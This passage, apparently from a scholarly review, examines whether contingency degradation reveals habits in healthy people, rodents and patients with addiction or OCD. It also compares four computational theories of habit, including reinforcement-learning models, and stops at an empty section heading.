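Instructions may also keep people goal-directed. In the 2009 snack experiment, people were told on the first day that they could stop pressing if they did not want more food. The one-day group took the test that same day, while the three-day group took it two days later. de Wit and colleagues point out that the groups might have differed because of how recently they had heard this instruction, not how much they had practiced. In their own versions, people heard the instruction every day, and the difference did not appear. They suspect the timing matters little, but no experiment has varied it alone.

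Molinero and colleagues prompted people much more. They told them at the outset that coins could come without a press and reminded them of the instructions on the second and third days. After every two-minute block, people also rated how far their pressing had produced or prevented the coins. Each person had done this at least 28 times by the first test on the third day. Shanks and Dickinson had measured judgment and performance in separate groups so that judging would not influence performance.

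People also seem to have pressed less under a changed contingency if they had experienced it before. In the first and third experiments, people met the new rule with the extra shape on the first day. When it returned on the third day, they pressed in 36% to 40% of the test seconds. People meeting it for the first time, on the first day of those experiments or the third day of the second experiment, pressed in 48% to 63%. This comparison is only suggestive because it is partly between different groups of people. Still, the gap is much larger than any produced by training one key four times as much as the other. Bouton's rats became goal-directed again after a surprise, and people may have responded similarly to a test they could anticipate.

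### Whether rodents would form habits under these conditions

Molinero and colleagues consider the effect of training in animals widely replicated, but Nebe and colleagues mention conflicting recent results. The rodent experiments described earlier suggest that the effect depends heavily on conditions.

The human experiments have several features that tend to keep rats goal-directed. Every experiment trained at least two responses, which lets researchers compare the responses within each person. de Wit and colleagues suggest that having two responses may have prevented habits in their first three experiments, where people chose between them. In the snack experiments, only one key worked at a time, but the experimenters mixed the two kinds of block, whereas animals usually practice a single response without interruption.

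Molinero and colleagues also effectively used a ratio schedule, since each additional second with a press brought another 0.6 chance of coins. The snack experiments used an interval schedule, which favors habits in rodents, so the schedule can't explain all the failures. The number of responses can't explain why the 2009 experiment succeeded either, because that experiment also trained two responses. It had only 31 participants, so its result may have been due to chance.

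The difference between species may therefore be smaller than it looks. Rodents show the clearest loss of sensitivity after long training on one response under an interval schedule, and none of these human experiments reproduced those conditions. A human experiment under those conditions, with separate groups for short and long training and no questions about cause until the end, would show how much of the difference is due to the way people reason.

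## Comparisons of patients with healthy people

Researchers studying healthy people test whether longer practice makes them persist in an action after its contingency is degraded. Clinical researchers keep the practice short and test whether patients persist more than healthy people do. Compulsive behavior looks like habit. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may repeat an action while knowing it is excessive, and a person with an addiction may keep seeking a drug that harms them and gives them less and less pleasure.

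### A task with free coins

Ersche, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits*, studied cocaine addiction with a task that other researchers later used for OCD. An empty white vase appears on a screen, and pressing a key fills it with flowers. A press also wins a 20-pence coin with probability 0.6. Each block has 120 one-second trials with no visible boundary between them. In some blocks, coins also come in trials without a press.

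| Blocks | P(coin, given a press) | P(coin, given no press) | ΔP | Expected coins if the person presses every second | Expected coins if the person never presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 72 | 0 |
| 4 and 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 72 | 36 |
| 5 and 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Only blocks 5 and 8 are contingency degradation in the strict sense. The degradation is partial in blocks 4 and 7, where each extra second with a press still adds 0.3 coins on average, so a person who wants coins should press as much as before.

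### Persistence with a mistaken belief

Ersche and colleagues tested 42 healthy men and 48 men with cocaine addiction, who had used the drug for 13 years on average. An earlier devaluation experiment had suggested that such patients acted out of habit, but those patients had also been slow to learn from rewards, which made the result hard to interpret. Degradation does not change the value of the reward, and the two groups gave similar ratings of how often they would pick up a 20-pence coin in the street.

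Neither group changed much under partial degradation. Under full degradation, when ΔP reached zero, the healthy men pressed less, but the patients as a group did not reliably do so (*p* = 0.014 for the difference between the groups' patterns). Still, three quarters of the patients pressed less under full degradation than when the coins depended on pressing, compared with 93% of the healthy men.

After each block, the men also rated how likely pressing was to win them money. Healthy men lowered their ratings when ΔP was zero, but patients continued to believe that pressing worked. Across both groups, men who gave higher ratings under full degradation pressed more (*r* = 0.51).

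Ersche and colleagues interpret the patients' persistence as habit, but it could also be goal-directed. A patient who wants coins and believes that pressing wins them has a good reason to press. The students in the experiments by Molinero and colleagues who had not noticed the change in contingency likewise had a good reason to continue.

Morris, Cyrzon and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern but drew a different conclusion in *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia*. They compared 25 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder with 25 healthy people. Participants tilted a vending machine on a screen one way to earn chocolates and the other way to earn crackers, each with probability 0.2 per second. One of the snacks then also came free, with the same probability, in seconds when they didn't tilt the machine. The researchers warned participants that the machine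 was malfunctioning and asked them to find the action that still caused snacks to drop.

Healthy people came to prefer the action whose snack was not also given for free, and they rated the other action as less causal. The patients did neither, although they received about as many free snacks. Earlier, when one action was rewarded four times as often as the other, the patients learned to choose it as readily as the healthy people did. Morris and colleagues concluded that the patients could learn which action was rewarded more often but had trouble learning what their actions caused. This explanation also fits the cocaine result at least as well as habit does.

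The wording of the rating question complicates the cocaine study. Taken literally, the question was about the probability of a coin given a press, which was 60% in every block. The blocks differed in how often coins came without a press. A patient who gave the same rating throughout could have been answering accurately, while the healthy men took the question to be about whether pressing caused the coins.

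Pressing can also produce the belief that pressing earns coins, because a man who presses in nearly every second sees few free coins before he gives his rating. A habit could have come first and kept him from finding out that pressing was useless. The cocaine result therefore doesn't establish whether participants kept pressing out of habit or because they failed to detect the change.

### Persistence with a correct belief

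Continued pressing is better evidence of habit when the person knows that it makes no difference, because ignorance can't explain it. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019) reported this pattern in OCD. It used the task from which Ersche and colleagues developed theirs, with 12 two-minute blocks that had positive, zero or negative contingencies. For each block, the 27 patients and 27 healthy people rated the effect of pressing from −100 (it always prevented the reward) to 100 (it always caused the reward). These ratings are about cause, so they avoid the ambiguity in Ersche and colleagues' later study.

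The table gives averages for four of the blocks.

| P(reward, given a press) | P(reward, given no press) | ΔP | Presses per second: healthy | Presses per second: OCD | Rating: healthy | Rating: OCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 56 | 54 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 22 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.29 | 0.32 | −13 | −9 |

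Patients pressed more than healthy people when ΔP was 0.3 (*p* = 0.017), but the two groups' ratings did not reliably differ at any contingency. Vaghi and colleagues concluded that the patients knew what their actions did but used that knowledge less. People with OCD often describe their compulsions similarly.

Molinero and colleagues object that the clearest difference in pressing came in the block where pressing still increased the chance of reward. At the rates in the second row of the table, a patient could expect about 55 rewards in that block and a healthy person about 50. The patients also rated pressing as somewhat more effective in that block. The difference in ratings was not reliable, but a modest difference could easily go undetected with groups of 27. When pressing reduced the chance of reward, patients pressed no more than healthy people did.

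The blocks where ΔP was zero are a fairer test. The two groups' ratings were almost identical in these blocks. Compared with the first row of the table, pressing fell by about half in healthy people and about a third in patients, and the groups differed on a score that adjusts for each person's usual rate of pressing (*p* = 0.03). The difference in pressing across all the zero-contingency blocks fell short of significance (*p* = 0.08), and there was no difference between the groups when the contingency fell from 0.3 to zero. These results are some evidence of a gap between knowledge and action, but not strong evidence.

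#### Why people said they kept pressing

Vaghi and colleagues also asked people what they had done when pressing made no difference. All 27 healthy people and all 22 patients who answered had recognized this. Ten of these patients said they had kept pressing anyway, compared with one healthy person.

Only two patients explained their behavior as habit, for example by saying that they couldn't stop. Three said they were checking whether the rewards had changed, and three pressed in case not pressing made the rewards stop. One said that pressing was entertaining and lost them nothing. These other explanations are reasons for acting, and checking is reasonable in a task where the rule keeps changing. People don't always know why they did something, so a patient acting out of habit might have made up a reason afterwards. Still, even when patients understood the contingency correctly, habit isn't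 the only possible explanation for their pressing.

#### Other evidence on OCD

*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* reports a similar gap in a task where people made predictions in an environment that sometimes changed without warning. After a change, patients with OCD adjusted their confidence correctly, as healthy people did, but their actions mostly did not reflect that confidence.

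But patients do not always know what their actions produce. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* describes an earlier devaluation experiment in which patients kept responding for outcomes that were no longer worth any points. They knew which response went with each signal but knew less than healthy people about which outcome each action produced. According to de Wit and colleagues, the patients' failures in that test were related to this weaker knowledge. In that experiment, people had to learn several actions and outcomes, which may be harder than judging the effect of one key.

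In *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour* (2023), Biria, Banca and colleagues then gave the task with the vase to 31 people with OCD and 30 healthy people. Both groups pressed less as the contingency weakened, by about the same amount. Biria and colleagues note that their version was simpler than the 2019 task, which may be why the patients' difficulty did not appear. The original difference may also have been small or partly due to chance.

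They also used a brain scanner to measure two chemical messengers: glutamate, which excites nerve cells, and GABA, which quiets them. People with more glutamate relative to GABA in the supplementary motor area, which helps start and stop voluntary movements, reduced their pressing less under degradation, though the relation was weak (*r* = 0.26, *p* = 0.06 after correction for multiple tests). In the anterior cingulate cortex, which includes the area marmosets needed to reduce their responding, a similar relation appeared only in the patients (*r* = 0.38, corrected *p* = 0.04).

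The measure of habit in this analysis was the number of presses under degradation minus the number before it. A person who halves their pressing, from 0.2 presses a second to 0.1, gets the same score as someone who goes from 0.9 to 0.8. Biria and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores such differences in overall pressing. The patients had more glutamate and less GABA in the anterior cingulate than healthy people, but performed no worse on the task.

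Ersche and colleagues measured glutamate in the putamen, which corresponds roughly to the dorsolateral striatum in rodents. Patients with cocaine addiction had less glutamate there than healthy men, but neither the amount of glutamate nor its ratio to a related chemical was associated with how they responded to degradation. The ratio was associated only with how automatic the patients said their everyday behavior was.

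### Measuring what people know

A degradation test needs a separate measure of what each person knows, because we can't tell a mistaken belief from a habit by response rates alone. The 2019 study comes closest to giving the most useful figure, the number of people who keep pressing even though they know it is useless.

A better measure would be to ask people to estimate separately how often rewards come with a press and how often they come without one. Researchers could then calculate both the true ΔP and the ΔP the person believes in. Because such questions may change how people press, some participants should answer them only at the end. A small charge for each press, as in Shanks and Dickinson's experiment, would also help.

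### Whether six minutes can form a habit

Ersche and colleagues write that three blocks are long enough to induce habits in people, and Biria and colleagues repeat this. Both cite de Wit and colleagues, who found some responding for devalued outcomes. This responding could reflect habit, but longer training did not increase it.

In three blocks, which last six minutes in total, participants can earn at most about 216 coins, on the kind of schedule that tends to keep rodents goal-directed. Molinero and colleagues found that students were not reliably more persistent after 24 blocks than after six.

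Some recent experiments have had more success producing habits in people. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding within a single session of about an hour. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved training into daily life with a phone game and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Habits can form in experiments, but these results don't show that six minutes of pressing one key is enough to form a habit.

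Patients might form habits faster than healthy people, but testing this requires varying the amount of training in both groups. De Wit and colleagues describe a devaluation experiment that did this, in which people learned to avoid shocks. Patients with OCD did as well as healthy people after three trials with each signal but worse after another 30. The patients' worse performance could still reflect weaker goal-directed control rather than stronger habits. Vaghi and colleagues found no effect of repetition in their degradation task, although its frequent changes of contingency could have hidden one.

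### What differences between groups can't show about causes

Researchers can't assign people at random to have an addiction or OCD, so any difference on the task may come from something else that differs between the groups. In the cocaine study, the patients averaged 11 years of education and the healthy men nearly 16. Ersche and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment is uncertain when the groups overlap so little. All the patients also tested positive for cocaine on the day, so recent use could have affected their attention or learning.

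Men who had used cocaine for longer reduced their pressing less. This would be expected if the drug caused the problem, but also if people who are slow to notice that an action has stopped working find it harder to quit. Experiments on rats can separate these possibilities because the experimenter decides which animals get the drug. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the rats given the higher dose were more sensitive to degradation than the control rats.

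Medication also complicates the OCD studies, since 19 of the 27 patients in the 2019 study and 25 of the 31 in the 2023 study were taking it. Vaghi and colleagues found no sign that it affected their results, but their sample was too small to settle the question. They also found no relation between how severe patients' symptoms were and how much those patients persisted under partial degradation, so the link between the task and compulsions in daily life is uncertain.

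The link with everyday habits is uncertain too. Ersche and colleagues found that people who described their daily behavior as more automatic adjusted less to degradation (*r* = −0.23), but only when they analyzed patients and healthy men together. The patients both reported more automaticity and persisted more, so the difference between the groups could have produced much of this correlation. Nebe and colleagues found no association between laboratory measures of habit, including a degradation task, and healthy people's reports of their everyday habits.

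Treatment experiments would give better evidence about causes. Ersche and colleagues mention N-acetylcysteine, a drug that helps restore normal glutamate levels. It has made habitual behavior goal-directed again in animals, but nobody yet knows whether it does so in people. Researchers could randomly assign patients to this drug or a placebo, then test their response to free rewards and ask what they believe about the key.

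## Theories and computer simulations of the loss of sensitivity

A theory of habit has to explain why long training made mice insensitive to changes in what their action did, while some rats stayed sensitive after thousands of rewards. Four theories are precise enough to simulate on a computer. All four combine a flexible process with a less flexible one, but they differ on why training favors the less flexible one, and so they predict different effects of free outcomes on a habit.

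### Planning against stored values

The oldest of the four uses the distinction between model-based and model-free learning. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the two by what the agent stores. A model-based agent stores a model of its world, which consists of the probability T(s, a, s′) that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*, and the reward R(s) to expect in each situation. It works out what to do by following possible actions through the model. A model-free agent has no such model. It can instead store a value Q(s, a) for each action in each situation, which estimates the total future reward. Q-learning is the standard method for learning these values. After each action, the agent makes the update

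Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[*r* + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where *r* is the reward it has just received, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error, or how much better things went than the stored value implied.

This is why a model-based agent can respond to devaluation at once, while a model-free agent first has to meet the devalued outcome again.

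Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain runs both methods in parallel and uses whichever is more certain. Each method estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to reward:

Q(s, a) = R(s) if *s* ends the trial; otherwise Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′), summed over every possible *s′*

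Each method also tracks the variance of its estimate, which measures how far off the estimate might be. The estimate with the lower variance becomes the value of the action, and the animal tends to choose actions with higher values.

Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then go to a tray for its pellet. Planning has the advantage early on, because a single experience with the tray immediately changes the planned value of everything that leads to it. Stored values learn more slowly, because what happens at the tray affects the stored value of pressing the lever only through repeated updates. But each step of a planning search introduces errors that practice does not remove, while looking up a stored value introduces almost none. Both methods allow for the possibility that the task has changed, so they gradually discount old experience, and their estimates never become completely certain.

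A hypothetical example shows how these assumptions produce a habit. Suppose the variance of the planned value is 0.1/*n* + 0.01 and that of the stored value is 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of recent rewards for that action, and only the last 60 rewards count.

| Training | Recent rewards for each action | Variance of planned value | Variance of stored value | What controls the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
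| One action, short | 20 | 0.015 | 0.025 | Planning |
| One action, long | 60 | 0.012 | 0.008 | Stored value |
| Two actions, long | 30 | 0.013 | 0.017 | Planning |

With two actions, the animal divides its recent experience between them, so the stored values never become reliable enough to control its behavior. In simulations by Daw and colleagues, over about 100 rewarded trials, a single lever press became insensitive to devaluation, but pressing stayed sensitive when there were two actions and two foods. Going to the tray also stayed sensitive, because it is one step closer to the food and needs less search. This matches some rat data, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence on tray visits less persuasive.

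Daw and colleagues did not simulate free outcomes, but they expect planning to have an advantage after unexpected changes in contingency, because it needs less data. They also argue that experience of an outcome makes planning more certain. Free pellets provide both, so a degradation procedure could return control to planning and make a habit disappear during the test. Bouton's experiments with unexpected food raised the same worry. Even if the stored values kept control, they would eventually adapt, because the value of *not* pressing would rise as free pellets arrived.

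#### What would count against it

Rats keep pressing when they are less hungry unless they have already eaten the pellets in that state. Daw and colleagues suggest that this experience makes planning more certain, so that it takes over from the stored values, rather than teaching rats what the pellets are now worth. If so, rats whose model-free system no longer works should not need the experience. This is the clearest test of the theory, and a finding that these rats still need the experience would count strongly against it.

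The theory does not explain why a ratio schedule should protect against habit. Its simulated rats face separate trials, so they have no rate of pressing. Perez and Dickinson make the same objection to reinforcement-learning theories in general. These theories rely on the probability that an action is rewarded, but ratio-trained and interval-trained rats differ even when that probability is the same.

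### Correlation between response rate and outcome rate

Perez and Dickinson's own theory starts from that difference. They first set it out in 2019 and published it as *A theory of actions and habits* (2020). In the theory, an animal learns what its action does by noticing whether it gets more food when it responds more. It remembers its recent past as a series of short samples, 20 seconds each in the simulations, with a number of responses and outcomes in each. Goal-directed strength depends on the correlation between the two:

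correlation = Σ(*b* − mean of *b*)(*o* − mean of *o*) / √[Σ(*b* − mean of *b*)² × Σ(*o* − mean of *o*)²]

where *b* is the number of responses in a sample and *o* the number of outcomes. The table works this out for five samples. The simulated animals remembered 20 samples, or 400 seconds.

| Condition | Responses in each sample | Outcomes in each sample | Total outcomes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
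| Ratio schedule | 5, 10, 15, 20, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 1 | 12 | 0.90 |
| Interval schedule | 5, 10, 15, 20, 10 | 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 12 | 0.08 |
| Ratio schedule, steady responding | 12, 12, 11, 13, 12 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Degradation | 5, 10, 15, 20, 10 | 5, 3, 3, 5, 4 | 20 | 0 |

The number of responses and the number of outcomes are the same across the first three rows, so one response in five earns a reward in each. Only the first row gives the animal much evidence that responding more brings more food. In the last row, the probability of an outcome is 0.2 in every second, with or without a response, so the correlation disappears.

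The third row shows how a practiced animal's steady responding makes it insensitive to the contingency. The ratio schedule still rewards extra responses, but the animal now makes too few of them to notice that they earn more.

Goal-directed strength, *g*, is a weighted average of the current correlation and earlier ones. Habit strength, *h*, changes after each response according to a reward prediction error:

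- After a rewarded response, *h* rises by α₊[1 − (*g* + *h*)].
- After an unrewarded response, *h* falls by α₋(*g* + *h*).

The learning rate α₊ is larger than α₋, since otherwise the many unrewarded responses on these schedules would wipe out the habit. The probability of responding then depends on the sum of the two strengths:

*p* = 1 / [1 + e^(−τ(*Ig* + *h* − *C*))]

Here *I* is 1 if the animal wants the outcome and 0 if it does not, τ controls how sharply the probability changes, and *C* is the strength at which the probability reaches one half. Devaluation removes *g* from the sum and leaves *h*.

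Perez and Dickinson add the habit and goal-directed strengths because of a result in the 1983 experiment on ratio and interval schedules. After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats slowed to about the same rate as the interval-trained rats, which had not slowed at all. Both groups had earned food with the same probability per press, so their habits should have been equally strong. The ratio group's remaining presses therefore look like the habit without the goal-directed part.

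In their simulation, *g* reached about 0.4 by the third session on the ratio schedule, then declined as *h* grew and responding became steadier. On the interval schedule, *g* stayed near zero.

#### Evidence from other schedules

The theory explains some results that the amount of training can't. On a fixed-interval schedule, food becomes available after the same delay each time. Animals respond slowly after each reward and faster as the next one approaches, so their response rate keeps varying. DeRusso and colleagues (2010) found that responding on this schedule stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training, but became insensitive on a random-interval schedule.

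Having two levers also keeps the rat's pressing on each one varied, because a rat that is pressing one is not pressing the other. Perez and Dickinson found from the original data that Kosaki and Dickinson's rats switched levers about every ten seconds, and *g* stayed high in a simulation with that rate of switching. The theory implies that two levers should not prevent the loss of sensitivity if both produce the same food, because switching then makes no difference to how much food the rat gets. In Holland (2004), long-trained rats stayed sensitive when the two responses earned different foods and became insensitive when they earned the same one.

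One type of schedule has the same weak link between response rate and food as an interval schedule but does not reward waiting. Perez and Dickinson's model predicts that animals will eventually respond as fast on this schedule as on a matched ratio schedule. Two rat experiments agreed with this prediction, but another rat experiment and a human one found faster responding on the ratio schedule, which Perez and Dickinson call an anomaly for their model.

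Garr and Delamater's findings may be a more direct problem for the theory. After 60 sessions, their rats behaved more uniformly but were still sensitive to devaluation. Their response *rate* may still have varied from one 20-second sample to the next, so an experimenter would have to measure that variation and test devaluation in the same animals. If animals responded at a steady rate and were still sensitive to devaluation, that would count against the theory.

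#### What the equations imply about free outcomes

Perez and Dickinson simulated degradation with the goal-directed system alone and reproduced the 1998 result, in which rats pressed less when the free food was the same kind they were earning. Adding the habit system changes the prediction.

If each response earns a reward with probability *n*, the average change in habit strength per response is

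*n*α₊(1 − *S*) − (1 − *n*)α₋*S*

where *S* is the sum of *g* and *h*. The change is zero when *S* = *n*α₊/[*n*α₊ + (1 − *n*)α₋]. With a reward for one press in 20, and with α₊ 20 times as large as α₋, the sum settles at about 0.51. A goal-directed rat might reach this with *g* at 0.40 and *h* at 0.11.

Degradation then reduces *g* to zero, so the sum drops to 0.11 and the rat slows down. But each press still has a 1-in-20 chance of food, so habit strength grows whenever the rat presses, until *h* alone reaches 0.51. According to these equations, pressing should recover under continued degradation and end up as a habit. A decline that lasted many sessions would count against the full model, provided the rat kept pressing often enough for the habit to grow and fullness could not explain the decline.

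Perez and Dickinson predict that an action will become insensitive to devaluation after training with outcomes that do not depend on it. They knew of no experiment that had tested this. The third experiment by Crimmins and colleagues later did, and the action whose contingency had been degraded was no longer sensitive to devaluation.

Extinction, by contrast, should leave the rat's knowledge intact. With no outcomes in memory, the rat has no correlation to calculate, so *g* stays where it was. Responding stops because unrewarded presses push *h* below zero until it cancels *g*. This fits Rescorla's 1993 finding that devaluation affected an action just as much after extinction as without it. Under this theory, we can therefore learn little about the effects of adding free rewards from an experiment that stops all rewards.

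### Habit from repetition alone

In Perez and Dickinson's theory, reward strengthens habits. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) dropped that assumption. In its model, an animal strengthens a habit by repeating an action, whether or not the action earns a reward. A separate goal-directed process tracks outcomes, and reward affects habits only by giving the animal a reason to repeat the action.

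The rule for habit strength, *H*, has two parts. When the animal performs an action in a given situation, the strength of that action changes by

*H* ← *H* + α(1 − *H*)

and the strength of every other action in that situation changes by

*H* ← *H* − α*H*

Neither includes reward. If the strength starts at zero, it reaches 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ after *n* presses in a row. With a learning rate of 0.01, the strength is 0.01 after one press, about 0.40 after 50 presses and 0.99 after 500. The first 50 presses raise the strength much more than the last 50.

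A learning rate of 0.01 would be too high for most rats, because a rat that pressed 20 times a minute would have a nearly complete habit after 25 minutes. Bouton's estimate of 360 rewarded presses on a 30-second interval schedule amounts to about three hours of training, or 3,600 presses at that speed. A learning rate of 0.001 would give a habit strength of 0.97 after 3,600 presses.

The rule also makes habits hard to break. A rat that keeps pressing a degraded lever keeps its habit at full strength, even if no press earns anything. The habit weakens only when the rat does something else, so something other than habit has to make it stop pressing first. At a rate of 0.01, and if each second counts as one action, the habit's strength would take about 92 consecutive seconds without pressing to fall from 0.99 to 0.40.

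#### Tests of repetition

Repetition and reward are hard to separate in ordinary training because animals repeat rewarded actions. Nebe and colleagues designed two tasks to separate them. In one, they varied how often people chose an option independently of its value. In the other, they told people what to choose and gave no rewards. People who had chosen an option more often in training showed a stronger habit for it in the later test. This supports the idea that repetition contributes to habit independently of the option's value.

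However, this kind of habit had little relation to the older value-based measures, and the study found no overlap between its measures of habit, which included a degradation task. Repetition may therefore produce a tendency to repeat choices without being the reason that animals or people ignore a changed contingency.

Bouton's experiments with tones are a stronger challenge. Rats with the same number of rewarded presses became insensitive if every tone brought food but stayed sensitive if only half the tones did. If the two groups also made the same total number of presses, repetition can't explain the difference. The theory would also fail if animals made the same number of responses for different amounts of reward and only those given more reward formed habits.

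Reward schedules are also a problem for the idea that habits form through repetition alone. Rats press faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, so they should form habits sooner on ratio schedules, but experiments usually find the reverse. Miller and colleagues report that their full model reproduces the effect of the schedule. Perez and Dickinson object that it does so only by "importing arbitrary assumptions" about when the habitual and goal-directed processes are each in control.

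### A penalty for departing from a default policy

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, a paper that first appeared in 2022, asked why an agent should have habits at all. Their answer is that a simple summary of past behavior helps an agent learn new tasks of the same kind. They built an artificial agent from two neural networks that receive the same information. One network produces the control policy, π, which chooses the agent's actions. The other produces a default policy, π₀, which learns to imitate the control policy. Training adjusts both to make the following quantity as large as possible:

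expected reward − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

L(π₀) measures how complex the default policy is. Random noise in the connections of the default policy's network keeps the policy simple, because noisy connections can't store much detail. L(π | π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from the default, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The weight λ sets how much both penalties matter, though in practice Moskovitz and colleagues gave each its own weight.

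At first the default policy does not strongly favor any action, so the control policy can change freely. As the agent keeps pressing for reward, the default policy comes to favor pressing too. If pressing then stops producing reward, the control policy can abandon it only by departing from the default, which is penalized. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the same tendency that usually helps an agent generalize hinders it here.

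#### The simulated test

The agent had two actions, a lever press and "leisure". During training, a press earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and leisure always earned 0.1. Training lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials, in steps of 100. The rule then changed for 750 trials, and Moskovitz and colleagues measured the probability of pressing at the end. The longer the agent had trained, the more likely it was to still press. Removing the default policy weakened this effect. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this result to experiments that silence the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained rats.

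They tested the agent under two new sets of rules. In the omission version, pressing earned nothing, and leisure earned 0.1 half the time and 1.1 the other half. In the version they call contingency degradation, pressing also earned nothing, but leisure earned 0.1 as before. This condition is extinction, because the agent received no free reward. But their main text describes degradation as delivering rewards whether or not the agent performs the action.

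A short calculation shows how the penalty works, and how true degradation would compare. For a fixed default policy that presses with probability *d*, the best probability of pressing is

*p* = *d*e^(*x*/0.1) / [*d*e^(*x*/0.1) + (1 − *d*)e^(*y*/0.1)]

where *x* is the average reward for pressing, *y* is the average reward for leisure, and 0.1 is the weight Moskovitz and colleagues gave to departures from the default. The last two columns use a weak default, as after short training, and a strong one, as after long training. The strengths of these defaults are only examples.

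| Rule | Average reward for pressing | Average reward for leisure | Best *p* if the default is 0.60 | Best *p* if the default is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| Extinction (labeled contingency degradation) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| True degradation (not simulated) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.6 | Under 0.01 | 0.20 |

When the default is strong, the agent gains only 0.1 per trial in extinction by no longer pressing the lever, which is too little to outweigh the penalty for departing from the default. In omission it gains 0.6, which is usually enough. This describes only the start of the 750 trials. Pressing would keep declining after that, because the default policy continues to imitate the control policy.

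Extinction and true degradation give the same result here because pressing is worse than leisure by 0.1 in both. The simulation is still not a test of degradation, since it leaves out how the agent learns that the rule has changed, and that learning differs when presses still earn rewards. The omission version is better evidence that the model reproduces the effects of overtraining.

#### Whether Miller and colleagues tested degradation

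Miller and colleagues list insensitivity to contingency degradation among the results their model explains, but their test also appears to have been extinction. Moskovitz and colleagues, who include Miller, say they used the same task, and they describe the earlier simulation as one in which pressing persisted after rewards stopped. Ludvig gave a similar description in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), comparing degradation to flipping a light switch when the light is broken. A broken light never comes on, whereas in true degradation the light would come on just as often whether or not anyone touched the switch.

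Of the four theories, only Perez and Dickinson's comes with a simulation of free outcomes, and that simulation left out habits. None of the four has yet produced a simulation in which long training makes an animal ignore free outcomes while its action is still rewarded.

### Comparing the predictions

The table shows what each theory implies for a single, well-practiced action. Some entries follow from the theory's equations rather than from a published simulation.

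| Theory | Long training on a ratio schedule | Omission after long training | Return of sensitivity after a surprise or a change of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | Insensitive, as on an interval schedule | Slow decline, unless the change restores planning | Possible, because planning remains available |
| Perez and Dickinson | Sensitive for longer, then insensitive if responding becomes steady | Habit fades as presses go unrewarded; *g* can also turn negative | Not expected until response and outcome rates correlate again |
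| Miller and colleagues | Repetition favors habit; the result depends on how the two processes share control | Habit fades only as the animal does other things | Expected in a new place, where the animal has not repeated the action |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Insensitive once the default favors the action | Slower decline after longer training, as simulated | Depends on whether the default policy also applies in the new situation |

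#### Ratio schedules

Perez and Dickinson have the best explanation of why ratio schedules protect against habits, but they also predict that the protection wears off. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues found instead that the effect of devaluation appeared to grow with training. Perhaps their rats kept varying their response rate. If the rats did not, the result is a problem for all four theories, since each gives some reason to expect a habit after enough practice on one action.

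#### Omission

All four theories allow a well-trained animal to keep responding for a while when responding reduces the food it gets, so the slow adjustment of overtrained mice is little help in choosing between them. The theories differ in what ends the habit. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, each unrewarded response weakens it. In Miller and colleagues' theory, an unrewarded response strengthens it as much as a rewarded one, and the habit can fade only after the animal starts doing something else.

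In their theory, the goal-directed process therefore has to interrupt the habit. The same is true in the theory of Moskovitz and colleagues, where the default policy changes only after the control policy has begun to change. If either theory is right, an overtrained animal with a damaged goal-directed system should be very slow to stop responding under omission. Perez and Dickinson would still expect its habit to fade through lack of reward.

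#### Recovery

Bouton's rats were habitual in the chamber where they had trained longest but goal-directed in others. This fits the theory of Miller and colleagues, in which repetition strengthens an action only in the situation where the animal repeats it. It fits the theory of Daw and colleagues less directly. Planning is always available in their theory, but they would need to explain why a stored value stops being reliable in a new chamber.

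Perez and Dickinson can explain why the rat's habit weakens in a new chamber, which does not trigger the habit as strongly. They can't easily explain why the rat becomes *goal-directed* there, because a new chamber does not raise *g*. They have the same difficulty explaining why overtrained mice became sensitive again when Manusky and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum.

Moskovitz and colleagues can explain the silencing result as the removal of the default policy, but the effect of changing the chamber is harder for them to explain. Their model favors a simple default policy, which in their other simulations learned to ignore details such as the agent's current goal. A simple default policy would tend to carry over to a similar chamber, but the habits in Bouton's experiments did not.

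All of these theories have difficulty explaining the effects of surprises. An unexpected food in the home cage doesn't change the lever's history or the number of times the rat has pressed it. Daw and colleagues come closest to an explanation, because an agent could reasonably take a surprise as a sign that the world has changed and its old stored values are out of date. But in their simulations the expected rate of change is part of the agent's starting assumptions, so they would have to let surprises raise it to account for these effects.

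#### An experiment that would separate them

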